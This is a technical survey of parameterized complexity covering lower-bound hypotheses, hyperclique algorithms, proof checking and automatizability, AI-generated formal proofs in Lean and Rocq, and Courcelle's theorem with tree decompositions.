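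- If p is below T(g(k)), then p is bounded by a function of k alone, and so is 2^h(p).

In both cases Clique takes FPT time, which contradicts FPT ≠ W[1]. The algorithm with running time 2^h(p) therefore cannot exist.

For example, Clique translates into a CNF formula with about k·log₂ n variables if clause length can grow with log n. Clique would be FPT if an algorithm solved every CNF formula with p variables in 2^√p steps, up to a polynomial factor. Since √p is at most p/j when p is at least j², the cutoff is T(j) = j². For j = k = 10, the cutoff is 100 variables, which the formula reaches at about 1,000 vertices. At n = 2^20, about a million vertices, the formula has 200 variables and 2^√200 is only about 18,000.

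This does not conflict with the refutation of ETH, because the new algorithms are for formulas with clauses of fixed length. The assumption FPT ≠ W[1] therefore still rules out most kinds of algorithm for general CNF formulas that are subexponential in the number of variables.

The qualifier "most kinds" is needed because the argument requires a computable cutoff. The definition of FPT requires a computable f, and in the second case f depends on T. An exponent could in principle grow more slowly than p even though no program could calculate when it falls below p/j, and Molter's bounds do not exclude algorithms with such exponents. The cutoff is computable for exponents given by ordinary formulas, such as √p or p/log p, so this loss is minor compared with losing a fixed power.

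Molter uses this method to recover many bounds for problems parameterized by treewidth and to prove seven new bounds. For six of these, the excluded exponent matches the old one apart from the cutoff condition. The exception is the bound for Chromatic Number parameterized by the vertex cover number p, where the problem is to find the fewest colours that suffice for a graph. ETH excluded 2^o(p log p), and FPT ≠ W[1] excludes 2^O(p).

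The next table compares the assumptions on several problems, leaving out polynomial factors. An asterisk marks bounds that require a computable cutoff.

| Problem and parameter | Excluded by ETH | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex Cover, cover size k | 2^o(k) | False; SH excludes 2^(k^0.99) |
| Clique, clique size k | f(k)·n^o(k) | The k×k Clique Hypothesis excludes the same; FPT ≠ W[1] excludes only f(k)·n^c |
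| k×k Clique, number of rows k | 2^o(k log k) | Szeider's hypothesis assumes the same; SH excludes 2^(k^0.99) |
| Independent Set, treewidth t | 2^o(t) | FPT ≠ W[1] excludes the same* |
| Chromatic Number, vertex cover number p | 2^o(p log p) | FPT ≠ W[1] excludes 2^O(p); SH excludes 2^(p^0.99) |

No single assumption replaces ETH for all these problems. FPT ≠ W[1] has the longest track record within parameterized complexity and gives precise bounds, but only when a reduction can compress the choice of a clique into about log n units of the parameter. This approach cannot work for Vertex Cover parameterized by cover size, because that problem has a subexponential algorithm. SH works with almost any reduction from 3-SAT but gives less precise bounds. Nobody knows how to derive SH or the k×k Clique Hypothesis from FPT ≠ W[1].

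### Faster search for hypercliques

Another hypothesis about cliques, the Hyperclique Hypothesis, was refuted in November 2026. In a 3-uniform hypergraph, each hyperedge joins three vertices, whereas an edge in an ordinary graph joins two. A hyperclique is a set of vertices in which every triple is a hyperedge. The hypothesis was that finding a hyperclique of fixed size k takes essentially n^k steps in hypergraphs with n vertices whose hyperedges have three or more vertices.

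Cliques in ordinary graphs had always been easier to find because matrix multiplication speeds up the search. OpenAI recently lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to 2.25, so finding a clique of size k now takes about n^(0.75k) steps instead of n^(0.79k). For hypergraphs, however, researchers had proved that the usual way of designing such algorithms could not beat exhaustive search.

Fischer and, independently, Alman, Li and colleagues developed algorithms that find hypercliques faster than brute force (*Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force*, 2026). Fischer obtained the result in a long chat with one of OpenAI's models and refined it with one of Anthropic's, and Alman and colleagues credit their main result to ChatGPT. For hypercliques of four vertices in a 3-uniform hypergraph with n vertices, Fischer's algorithm takes O(n^3.99999) steps instead of n^4. For hypercliques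 of k vertices, it takes n^((1−ε)k) steps, where ε depends only on the size of the hyperedges.

The earlier impossibility proofs covered algorithms that multiply simple sums of the input numbers and add the results, and algorithms that combine the inputs in one fixed order. Grouping terms can save work that the first type has to do. For example, (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)·(c₁d₁ + … + cₙdₙ) expands into n² products, but adding up each bracket first takes only 2n + 1 multiplications. No single grouping is good enough for hypercliques, so Fischer's algorithm groups different parts of the sum differently.

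It creates those parts with an identity that swaps two indices. For numbers U_ij and V_ij, the sum of all products U_ij·V_ij equals the sum of all products U_ij·V_ji plus a correction (U_ij − U_ji)·(V_ij − V_ji) for every pair i < j. If each index has q values, the algorithm can combine the main terms after the swap into q larger ones, and there are q(q−1)/2 corrections. For q = 10, this gives 55 subproblems instead of 100. Their matrices are larger, but fast matrix multiplication keeps the extra work below the saving. The same identity, for q = 2, appears in Anthropic's refutation of ETH.

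The hyperclique algorithm of Alman and colleagues also solves Max-3-SAT, which asks for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. With n variables, it takes 2^((1−ε)n) steps for some ε > 0, which is faster than exhaustive search but still exponential. The refutation of ETH did not imply this result. Alman and colleagues point out that a Max-3-SAT instance can have about n³ clauses and that no sparsification lemma is available for it. In all known reductions to 3-SAT, the number of added variables grows at least in proportion to the number of clauses, which is too many for the new 3-SAT algorithms.

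Neither hyperclique algorithm threatens FPT ≠ W[1], because the exponent remains proportional to k. But they remove the support for many lower bounds on polynomial-time problems, just as the refutation of ETH did for exponential lower bounds. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues that such refutations make unconditional lower bounds more important. Nobody has yet proved even that some problem in NP needs circuits of more than linear size, so current work on unconditional bounds concentrates on restricted models such as constant-depth circuits.

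## Short proofs: checking k steps and finding them

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with proofs that a program had checked line by line. A formal proof is a certificate in which every line either is an assumption or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Its length is the number of lines, and its depth is the largest number of steps between an assumption and the conclusion. Either number could serve as the parameter k.

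### Checking a written proof

Resolution is a proof system with essentially one rule, and most modern satisfiability solvers are based on it. The rule derives "A or B" from the clauses "A or x" and "B or not x". A resolution refutation uses this rule to derive the empty clause from the clauses of a formula. No assignment can satisfy the empty clause, so the refutation proves that the formula is unsatisfiable.

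Suppose a formula has the clauses (x or y), (x or not y), (not x or z) and (not x or not z). The first two give x, the last two give "not x", and these two results give the empty clause. The refutation has seven lines, including the four original clauses. To check a derived line, we compare it with the two lines it came from. With n variables, each line has at most n literals, so checking s lines takes about s·n steps. At a billion steps a second, checking a refutation with a million lines and 1,000 variables takes about a second.

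### Asking whether a short proof exists

Finding a proof is a different problem from checking one. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how fast a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of length n. If the time grew only about as fast as n or n², he wrote, machines could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions.

The parameterized form of this question uses a nondeterministic Turing machine, which may have several permitted moves at each step and accepts its input if some sequence of moves leads to an accepting state. Given the machine, an input and a number k, we ask whether the machine can accept the input within k steps. An accepting run is like a proof of k steps, since a checker only has to look up each move in the machine's table of permitted moves. *Approximating the MaxCover Problem with Bounded Frequencies in FPT Time* (2013) credits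 Marco Cesati with proving that finding such a run is W[1]-complete.

The difficulty depends on how many moves are possible at each step. If there are never more than ten, an algorithm can try all 10^k runs, and the problem is FPT. But the machine is part of the input, so the number of moves can grow with n, and there can be about n^k runs. The same distinction applies to proofs. If k counts symbols from an alphabet of 100, there are 100^k strings to try, which is FPT but infeasible for any real proof. If k counts steps and each step can cite any theorem in a library of 10,000, there are 10^40 ways to choose ten citations.

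We can show that the problem is W[1]-hard by building a machine that searches a graph for a clique of size k. Its tape alphabet has one symbol per vertex. The machine writes k guessed vertices on its tape, then stores each in its state in turn while it sweeps across the others, and rejects if it finds a pair without an edge. The number of steps, which is the new parameter, is about 2k² however large the graph is (about 200 for k = 10), so this is a valid parameterized reduction.

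The reverse reduction records a run as a table, with one row for each moment and one column for each tape cell. In k steps the machine can reach at most k + 1 cells, so the table has about k² entries. For each window of two rows by three columns, we make a vertex for every way of filling it that obeys the machine's rules. We join vertices for different windows if their contents agree wherever the windows overlap. A clique with one vertex for each window describes a complete accepting run. The proof of the Cook–Levin theorem, which established that satisfiability is NP-complete, uses the same kind of table. *Confronting Intractability via Parameters* presents the result about short runs as the parameterized analogue of that theorem.

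Real proofs often combine a few ideas with a lot of routine calculation. In the corresponding problem, the machine can take at most m steps and can choose between moves in at most k of them. Cesati showed that this version is W[P]-complete, so it is probably even harder. Checking is still easy, because a checker who knows the k choices can run the machine.

### Finding short resolution refutations

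For resolution, researchers study a weaker goal than finding the shortest refutation, called automatizability. A proof system is automatizable if some algorithm finds a refutation in time polynomial in r + s, where r is the size of the formula and s is the length of its shortest refutation. The algorithm may return a longer refutation than the shortest one, and it is allowed more time when every refutation is long.

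Michael Alekhnovich and Alexander Razborov showed that even this is impossible unless W[P] = FPT. Their proof concerns the smallest number of inputs that must be true for a circuit of AND and OR gates to output true. If resolution were automatizable, an FPT algorithm could estimate this number to within a constant factor. They showed how to turn such an estimate into an exact randomised algorithm for a W[P]-complete problem, and other researchers later removed the randomness.

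Atserias and Müller (2019), in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, replaced this assumption with P ≠ NP. No weaker assumption would do, because resolution is automatizable if P = NP. Their proof translates a 3-SAT formula F into a formula G that, roughly, describes a resolution refutation of F of some moderate length. If F is satisfiable, no such refutation exists, because a satisfying assignment would make some literal true in every line, and the last line contains no literals. Following the assignment through the supposed refutation line by line gives a short refutation of G.

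If F is unsatisfiable, that argument doesn't work, and refuting G would mean proving that F has no refutation of the given length. Atserias and Müller expected this to be hard for resolution but could not prove it for the natural version of G, so they used a more complicated one. For a formula G of size r, the shortest refutation has fewer than r^c lines if F is satisfiable and more than 2^(r^(1/d)) if it is not, where c can be close to 1 and d close to 2. At r = 10,000, that is roughly 10^4 lines against 10^30. An efficient algorithm for finding refutations could therefore determine whether F is satisfiable, which would solve 3-SAT.

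An older result excluded slightly more than polynomial time, n^((log log n)^0.14), under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. For general resolution, Atserias and Müller's theorem now supports that bound, because it excludes all running times of the form 2^((log n)^c) unless every problem in NP can be solved that fast. The new 3-SAT algorithms are far too slow for that. For tree-like resolution, where a line has to be derived again each time it is used, an algorithm with a running time of this form exists. The older bound has lost its support there, and only Alekhnovich and Razborov's exclusion of polynomial time remains.

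Width, the largest number of literals in any line, is a more helpful parameter for finding refutations. If a refutation of width w exists, an algorithm can find one by deriving every clause it can with at most w literals. For 100 variables, there are about 1.3 million clauses with at most 3 literals and about 1.9 × 10^16 with at most 10. The running time is n^O(w), and Atserias and Müller note that n^Ω(w), an exponent at least proportional to w, is necessary in general.

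### A shallow proof can be very long

A proof's depth is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. Atserias and Müller describe a refutation that exists for every unsatisfiable formula with n variables. It is a binary tree that splits on one variable at each level, so its depth is only n, but it has 2^(n+1) − 1 lines. That is about two million lines for 20 variables and about 2.5 × 10^30 for 100 variables, which is too many to write down, let alone check.

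If every step has b premises and the proof is a tree of depth d, it can have b^d leaves. With b = 5 and d = 10, a full tree has 9,765,625 leaves and 2,441,406 steps above them. A program could check that many simple steps in seconds. A person who spent one minute on each step would need about 20 years of full-time work.

Small depth does help when somebody else finds the mistake. If a conclusion is false, either the step leading to it is invalid or at least one of its five premises is false. A challenger can point to a false premise, and the same reasoning applies one level down. After at most ten steps, the challenger and checker reach an invalid step or a false assumption. The checker has read no more than 50 premises, and 24 bits are enough to identify which of the 9.8 million branches they followed. Protocols for debate between AI systems use this idea. The method depends on a challenger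 who can find the fault and wants to report it, since an unchallenged proof may still be wrong.

Reusing steps can also shorten a proof. Suppose each of the ten levels below the conclusion contains only five different statements, and every statement above the bottom level follows from all five on the next level down. Written as a tree, the proof still has 9.8 million leaves. If each statement appears once and later steps refer back to it, the proof has 51 lines. There are then at most 51 steps to check, though the depth is still ten.

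### Hard work inside a single step

The number of lines reflects the work of checking only if each line is quick to check, but a single line can require an enormous calculation. Type inference in the programming language ML is the standard example. The compiler works out each expression's type, the kind of data it stands for, so that programmers don't have to declare it.

Let x₀ be the function that returns its argument unchanged. Its type is a → a, where a can be any type. Let x₁ be the pair (x₀, x₀), x₂ the pair (x₁, x₁), and so on. The two copies in a pair can be used with different types, so x₁ has the type (a → a, b → b), the type of x₂ has four variables, and the type of x₃ has eight. After 30 such definitions, the type has 2^30 variables, or more than a billion, although the program fits on one page.

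A compiler can infer types by replacing each defined name with its definition and then solving the resulting type equations. Solving the equations is fast relative to their size, but *The Complexity of Flow Analysis in Higher-Order Languages* (2013) notes that the first stage can require exponential work. No method can avoid this in general because, as *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) explains, any problem solvable in exponential time can be translated into ML type inference.

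The usual parameter is the nesting depth k of the definitions, which is rarely large in real programs. If each definition uses earlier ones at most twice, as in the example, type inference takes roughly 2^k·n steps and is FPT. The number of uses must also be bounded, because three levels that each list 1,000 copies of the previous one produce a type with a billion variables from about 3,000 names. With b uses per level, the type grows as b^k, as does a proof tree with b premises per step.

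The same issue arises in proof assistants, which are programs that help people write and check formal proofs. In Lean, a proof is a piece of code called a term, and the statement it proves is the term's type. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks proof terms from untrusted sources. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing, which may require evaluating them. For example, it can calculate 2 + 2 to confirm that it equals 4.

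A proof can consist of one line stating that a program returns "true", which the proof checker's kernel verifies by running the program. If the program takes 2^50 steps, so does checking that line. A generator can often replace it with many lines that record intermediate results, which makes the proof longer but each line faster to check. A useful bound on checking time has to cover both the number of lines and the work needed to check each one.

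### Machine-checked proofs in 2026

AI systems now write proofs far longer than people could check by hand. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles's original proof ran to 129 pages, while Claude's has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Lean can check each of these theorems once and then reuse it.

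Checking a long proof can take a lot of time, even when that time is close to the proof's length. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, to examine the code, and his computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he reports that he succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

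Formal proofs can also cover software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked the proofs.

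The proofs started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only some inputs, but each proof covers every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. While trying to write the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the guarantee. The guarantee covers 239 specified entry points to the libraries, in single-threaded programs running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Within that model, the programs exit without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. They could still return a wrong answer that none of the tests checked for.

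### What people still have to check

People still have to decide whether the formal statement is the one they wanted, as Szeider did for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any proof of it.

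For this reason, a mistake that makes a statement false is less dangerous than one that makes it too easy to prove. If the statement also required a to be less than 0, for example, no natural number would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

The formal statement may also cover only part of what a paper claims. About 45 percent of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. Xena found that for around 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered more.

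A similar gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers claiming to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers only one counterexample, which would be enough to refute the conjecture. The papers claim that there are infinitely many.

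Even short statements can take a long time to compare, because they may depend on many definitions. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that preparing definitions and theorem statements for people to audit was the main human bottleneck, and harder than writing the proofs. Much of the time went into making Claude's definitions readable. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise find that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifying what a program should do and modelling how it behaves. They work for a company that sells verification services, but Succinct's experience supports their finding.

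The number of lines a person must read to understand the statement is therefore a natural parameter for human checking. It can be far smaller than the length of the proof, and software can trace which definitions the statement depends on, so the checker need not rely on the generator for the count. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in 2026, the file with the final statement imports more than 250,000 lines of Lean, but only about 5,600 contain definitions needed to understand the statement. Reading those at one line a minute would take about 93 hours. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that are complicated to describe. In November, Buzzard had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

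## Tree-like structures: Courcelle's theorem

Treewidth describes the structure of a whole graph, whereas the parameters so far have mostly counted something, such as the vertices in a cover or the lines of a proof. Many problems that are NP-hard on general graphs can be solved in linear time on graphs of small treewidth, and Bruno Courcelle published a theorem in 1990 that explains why. It covers every property that can be expressed in a certain logical language, so these properties don't each need a new algorithm.

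### Dividing a graph into bags

A tree decomposition arranges overlapping groups of vertices, called bags, in a tree. Cai, Goharshady and colleagues (2026), in *Series-Parallel-Loop Decompositions of Control-flow Graphs*, give the three conditions it has to meet:

- every vertex is in at least one bag;
- for every edge, some bag contains both ends;
- the bags that contain any given vertex form a connected part of the tree.

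If the largest bag has b vertices, the decomposition has width b − 1. A graph's treewidth is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. Trees have treewidth 1 because they need only one bag per edge, each with two vertices. A square grid with m rows and m columns has treewidth m.

The conditions ensure that a bag separates the parts of the graph on either side of it. After processing one side, an algorithm therefore only has to store how that side constrains the few vertices in the bag.

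The Moser spindle, for example, is a graph with seven vertices, A to G. Triangles ABC and BCD share the edge BC, triangles AEF and EFG share the edge EF, and one more edge joins D to G. The bags {A, B, C, D}, {A, D, G} and {A, E, F, G}, arranged in a row, form a tree decomposition of the graph. The largest bag has four vertices, so the width is 3.

### Three-colouring with a table for each bag

To decide whether three colours are enough, an algorithm makes a table for each bag, starting at the leaves of the tree. The table lists every colouring of the bag's vertices, so it has at most 3^(w+1) rows for a decomposition of width w. The algorithm deletes any row that gives both ends of an edge the same colour. It also deletes a row if some child bag's table has no remaining row that agrees with it on the vertices the two bags share.

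We can take {A, D, G} as the root and the other two bags as its children. In {A, B, C, D}, the vertices B and C have different colours, and A and D must both take the third, so A and D match in every surviving row. By the same reasoning, A and G match in the other child. At the root, D and G would both have to match A, but the edge between D and G requires different colours. No row survives, so the graph has no 3-colouring.

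| Bag | Rows | Rows that respect the bag's own edges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C, D} | 81 | 6 | A and D match |
| {A, E, F, G} | 81 | 6 | A and G match |
| {A, D, G} (root) | 27 | 18 | No row agrees with both children |

Without the edge D–G, three rows would remain at the root, one for each colour that A, D and G could share. The algorithm could then recover a full colouring by going back down the tree and picking a matching row from each table.

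The tables have 189 rows in total, while the whole graph has 2,187 colourings. The saving grows with the graph. A graph with 10,000 vertices and treewidth 3 has 3^10,000 colourings but needs at most 10,000 bags and 810,000 rows. At treewidth 20, however, a single table can have about 10^10 rows.

Researchers expect that no algorithm can improve on the base 3. *Tight Bounds for some Classical Problems Parameterized by Cutwidth* (2025) based this on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has since turned out to be false. *k-SUM Hardness Implies Treewidth-SETH* (Lampis, 2025) bases it instead on the assumed hardness of the k-SUM problem. In k-SUM, we are given k lists of n integers and must decide whether we can pick one from each list so that they add up to 0. The standard algorithm takes about n^(k/2) steps. Lampis translates k-SUM into the satisfiability of a logical formula of treewidth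 about (k/2)·log₂ n, which in turn translates into colouring. An algorithm for 3-colouring that took 2.99^w steps, up to a polynomial factor, would therefore solve k-SUM in fewer than n^(k/2) steps for large k. A recent algorithm for k = 3 takes fewer than n² steps but not fewer than n^1.5, so this argument still holds.

### Monadic second-order logic

First-order logic makes statements about single vertices: "for every vertex x", "there is a vertex y", "x and y are adjacent". Monadic second-order logic, or MSO, also allows statements about sets of vertices, such as "there is a set R". In this logic, we can write 3-colourability as follows:

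∃R ∃G ∃B [ ∀x (x∈R ∨ x∈G ∨ x∈B) ∧ ∀x ∀y (edge(x,y) → ¬(x∈R ∧ y∈R) ∧ ¬(x∈G ∧ y∈G) ∧ ¬(x∈B ∧ y∈B)) ]

In words, there are three sets R, G and B such that every vertex is in at least one of them and no edge has both ends in the same set. If a vertex is in two of the sets, we can give it either colour.

A stronger version, MSO₂, also allows quantification over sets of edges. Hamiltonian Path requires this version because its formula has to express that some set of edges forms a single path through every vertex.

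By Courcelle's theorem, an algorithm can decide whether a graph with n vertices and treewidth w has the property expressed by any given MSO₂ formula φ in time f(φ, w)·n. The problem is therefore FPT when parameterized by treewidth and formula length together. *Algorithmic Meta-Theorems* (2009) lists 3-colourability and the existence of a Hamiltonian cycle among the properties decidable in linear time on graphs of bounded treewidth.

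Courcelle's theorem does not cover some problems, such as Metric Dimension, which asks for the smallest set of landmarks such that every vertex has a different list of distances to them. Distances can grow with the graph, and a formula of fixed length cannot compare them. *Problems in NP can Admit Double-Exponential Lower Bounds when Parameterized by Treewidth* (Foucaud, Galby and colleagues, 2024) reviews results showing that the problem remains hard on graphs of constant treewidth. It becomes FPT if the parameter also includes the largest distance in the graph, but the running time is then double-exponential in the treewidth. The proof that this is unavoidable assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This lower bound now also follows from the Satisfiability Hypothesis, because the reduction turns a formula with n variables into a graph whose treewidth is only about log n.

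### From a formula to an automaton

The usual proof of Courcelle's theorem, which *Courcelle's Theorem* (2011) outlines, turns the formula into a tree automaton, a simple machine that works its way up a tree from the leaves. At each node it enters one of finitely many states, determined only by the node's label and the states at its children. It accepts the tree if its state at the root is an accepting state. The 3-colouring algorithm works this way, with the list of surviving rows as the state. A bag of four vertices has 2^81 possible lists, which is huge but does not grow with n.

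For a general formula, we first write the decomposition as a labelled tree. Each label records which of the bag's vertices are adjacent and which of them also appear in the parent bag. Since a bag has at most w + 1 vertices, the number of different labels depends only on w. We then rewrite φ as a statement about this tree and build an automaton from the parts of the statement:

- For a basic statement, such as "x is in X", a small automaton is enough.
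- For "φ and ψ", we run the automata for φ and ψ side by side, so each new state is a pair of old ones.
- For "not φ", we swap the accepting and rejecting states.
- For "there is a set X", the automaton guesses which vertices are in X. To remove the guessing, we build another automaton whose state is the set of all states that some guess could have led to.

"For every set X" needs no separate rule, because it means that there is no set X for which the statement fails. The completed automaton takes one step per bag, which gives the factor of n in the running time.

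### The price of generality

Removing the guesses can turn an automaton with s states into one with 2^s states. This happens again each time the formula switches between "there is" and "for every". Ten states can become 1,024, then 2^1,024, which has 309 digits, and then 2 raised to that number. The function f is therefore a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the formula.

Markus Frick and Martin Grohe proved that, unless P = NP, f grows faster than any tower of fixed height whatever method is used, even if all the graphs are trees.

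Their proof uses short formulas that compare enormous numbers. We can write a number as a tree whose root has one child for each 1 in the number's binary form, with each child's subtree encoding the position of that 1. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, with 1s at positions 0 and 2, so its root has two children, which encode 0 and 2. Trees of height 4 can encode every number up to 65,535, and trees of height 5 every number below 2^65,536. A formula that tests whether two such trees encode the same number only has to grow in proportion to their height.

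A reduction can therefore encode the variable numbers of a 3-SAT formula as trees and express satisfiability with an MSO formula that hardly grows as the 3-SAT formula gets larger. If a tower of exponentials of fixed height bounded f, then the value of f for this MSO formula would be smaller than n for large n, and 3-SAT could be solved in polynomial time.

Lampis (2013), in *Model Checking Lower Bounds for Simple Graphs*, proved that no tower of fixed height is enough even on paths, where the only information is the length. The proof assumes E ≠ NE, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for time 2^O(n).

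These results concern the worst formulas, and checking a particular property can take much less computation. In practice, people usually design the tables for one problem by hand, as in the 3-colouring algorithm. There are also general tools. *Courcelle's Theorem* describes how the program MONA can build the automata and reduce them to the smallest equivalent ones. The paper also proposes treating the formula as a game between one player who tries to make it true and another who tries to make it false, which avoids constructing the whole automaton in advance.

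### Programs without goto

One of the main practical uses of treewidth is in compilers. A program's control-flow graph has a vertex for each instruction and an edge wherever execution can pass from one instruction to the next. Mikkel Thorup found that for C programs without goto statements, these graphs have treewidth at most 6, however long the program is.

Programs built only from nested branches and loops have control-flow graphs of treewidth at most 2. Thorup's analysis considers four further kinds of jump in C: leaving a loop early, skipping to its next iteration, returning from a function, and stopping the evaluation of a condition once its result is known. Each kind adds at most one to the treewidth, no matter how often the program uses it.

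The exact bound needed correcting after researchers found a C program without goto whose control-flow graph has treewidth 7. The choice of language also matters. Java has no goto, but its labelled break and continue statements can have a similar effect, as Gustedt, Mæhle and Telle explain in *The Treewidth of Java Programs*.

A bound of 7 is far lower than the values Komusiewicz and colleagues measured on other graphs, which often reached a tenth of the number of vertices.

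Compilers use this structure for register allocation, which assigns a program's variables to registers, the processor's few fast storage locations. Variables in use at the same time need different registers, so this is a graph colouring problem. Earlier exact methods for deciding whether all the variables fit could handle only 8 registers, while common x86 processors have 16. Cai and colleagues reached 20 by replacing tree decompositions with a decomposition that follows the program's syntax. This helps because it describes control-flow graphs more exactly than treewidth does, since many graphs of treewidth 7 could never be the control-flow graph of a program.

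A checker can confirm that a program contains no goto by scanning its text, whoever wrote it. However, small treewidth here describes only the routes that execution can take. It does not limit how many values the variables can hold, so some questions about the program's behaviour can still be hard.

### Graphs of large treewidth

Courcelle's theorem cannot extend much beyond bounded treewidth. On a large grid, an MSO formula can describe the run of a Turing machine, with a row for each step and a column for each tape cell. Sets of vertices record each cell's contents. The reduction from short runs to cliques used the same kind of table, but here the run can be as long as the grid allows.

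*Lower Bounds on the Complexity of MSO1 Model-Checking* (2011) credits the first result of this kind to Makowsky and Mariño. They considered families of graphs closed under topological minors, meaning that deleting parts of a graph or shortening its paths always gives another graph in the family. If such a family has unbounded treewidth, deciding MSO₂ properties on it is not FPT unless P = NP.

Kreutzer and Tazari (2010), in *Lower Bounds for the Complexity of Monadic Second-Order Logic*, needed closure only under taking subgraphs, but they also required the treewidth to exceed a certain power of log n and suitable graphs in the family to be easy enough to construct. Given a formula of length L, they find a graph in the family with at most 2^(L^δ) vertices, for some δ below 1, and encode the formula in one of its subgraphs. Even an XP algorithm for MSO₂ properties would then decide satisfiability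 in 2^(c·L^δ) steps, for some constant c.

Kreutzer and Tazari assumed that satisfiability has no subexponential algorithm, an assumption now known to be false. Their argument still works under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, because that hypothesis also rules out algorithms that run in time 2^(c·L^δ). The result can't be strengthened much, since MSO₂ is tractable on some subgraph-closed families whose treewidth is only slightly below log n.

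First-order logic, the basis of database query languages, remains tractable on far more graphs. A first-order formula can only describe the surroundings of a few vertices, up to a distance that depends on the formula. It can still express the existence of a clique or a dominating set of size k, so deciding first-order properties on general graphs is not FPT unless FPT = W[1]. But Frick and Grohe showed that every first-order property can be decided in linear time on planar graphs, even though planar graphs include large grids.

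Researchers spent decades looking for the exact boundary. Grohe, Kreutzer and Siebertz found it in 2017 for families closed under deleting vertices and edges, but their result only covers sparse graphs. Some dense graphs are also easy, such as complete graphs, which have the largest possible treewidth but whose vertices all look alike. *First-Order Model Checking on Monadically Stable Graph Classes* (Dreier et al., 2023) gives an FPT algorithm for families in which no first-order formula can define arbitrarily long orderings of the vertices.

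In November, Dreier, Mählmann and Toruńczyk (2026) proved in *First-Order Model Checking on Monadically Dependent Graph Classes* that first-order properties are FPT on every monadically dependent family closed under deleting vertices. A family is monadically dependent if no single first-order formula can encode every possible graph inside the family's members. The three had proved in 2024 that all other families closed under deleting vertices are hard, assuming FPT ≠ AW[*], which follows from FPT ≠ W[1]. Under that assumption, the two results together classify all such families.

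One hard family consists of the graphs made by taking any graph and putting a new vertex in the middle of each edge. These graphs are sparse, but the formula "x and y have a common neighbour" recovers the original edges, so deciding first-order properties is as hard on this family as on graphs in general.

The new algorithm takes about n^(3+ε) steps for a fixed formula, for any ε > 0. It uses a decomposition that repeatedly merges groups of vertices and settles whole blocks of edges at once. *Monadically Dependent Graph Classes Have Almost Bounded Merge-Width* (2026) shows how to compute such a decomposition with a width that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Earlier algorithms were too slow when the width grows, because their running time was a tower of exponentials in the width. Dreier and colleagues avoid the tower by counting only the vertex descriptions that occur in the graph.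 Relative to a set of u vertices, there are at most u^d of these, where d depends on the family and the complexity of the formula.

They have checked their results in Lean, but their definition of FPT is weaker than the one in this report's earlier sections because it doesn't require f to be computable.

### Who finds the decomposition

Algorithms for bounded treewidth need a tree decomposition. Computing treewidth is NP-hard, and Bonnet (2024), in *Treewidth Inapproximability and Tight ETH Lower Bound*, showed that even approximating it within a factor of 1.00005 is NP-hard. Bonnet's reduction also rules out subexponential algorithms under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to Brunner and colleagues, the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out algorithms that take 2^(n^0.99) steps.

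Finding an optimal tree decomposition is FPT with treewidth as the parameter, and other parameters can help too. *Treewidth Parameterized by Feedback Vertex Number*, by Molter, Zehavi and Zivan, gives an algorithm that finds one in 2^O(k) steps, up to a polynomial factor, where k is the smallest number of vertices whose removal leaves no cycles.

Finding a good decomposition quickly matters in practice. Thorup also gave a fast method for computing decompositions from a program's code, but its decompositions can be arbitrarily wide even for some programs whose control-flow graphs have treewidth 3. The developers of SDCC, a C compiler for small embedded processors, stopped relying on this method alone in version 3.7.0, and compilation became much faster.

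Checking a decomposition is much easier than finding one. A checker can confirm the first two conditions by going through the vertices and edges. For the third, it takes each vertex, counts the bags that contain it, and subtracts the number of tree links between those bags. The bags are connected exactly when the result is 1. In the Moser spindle, for example, A is in three bags with two links between them, so the result is 1.

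A generator can therefore supply the decomposition as part of a certificate. The checker reads the width and fills in the tables itself, so it can confirm both "yes" and "no" answers. This helps with 3-colouring, because nobody knows a short certificate that works for every graph without a 3-colouring. For a graph with 10,000 vertices and a decomposition of width 7, the tables have at most about 66 million rows in total.

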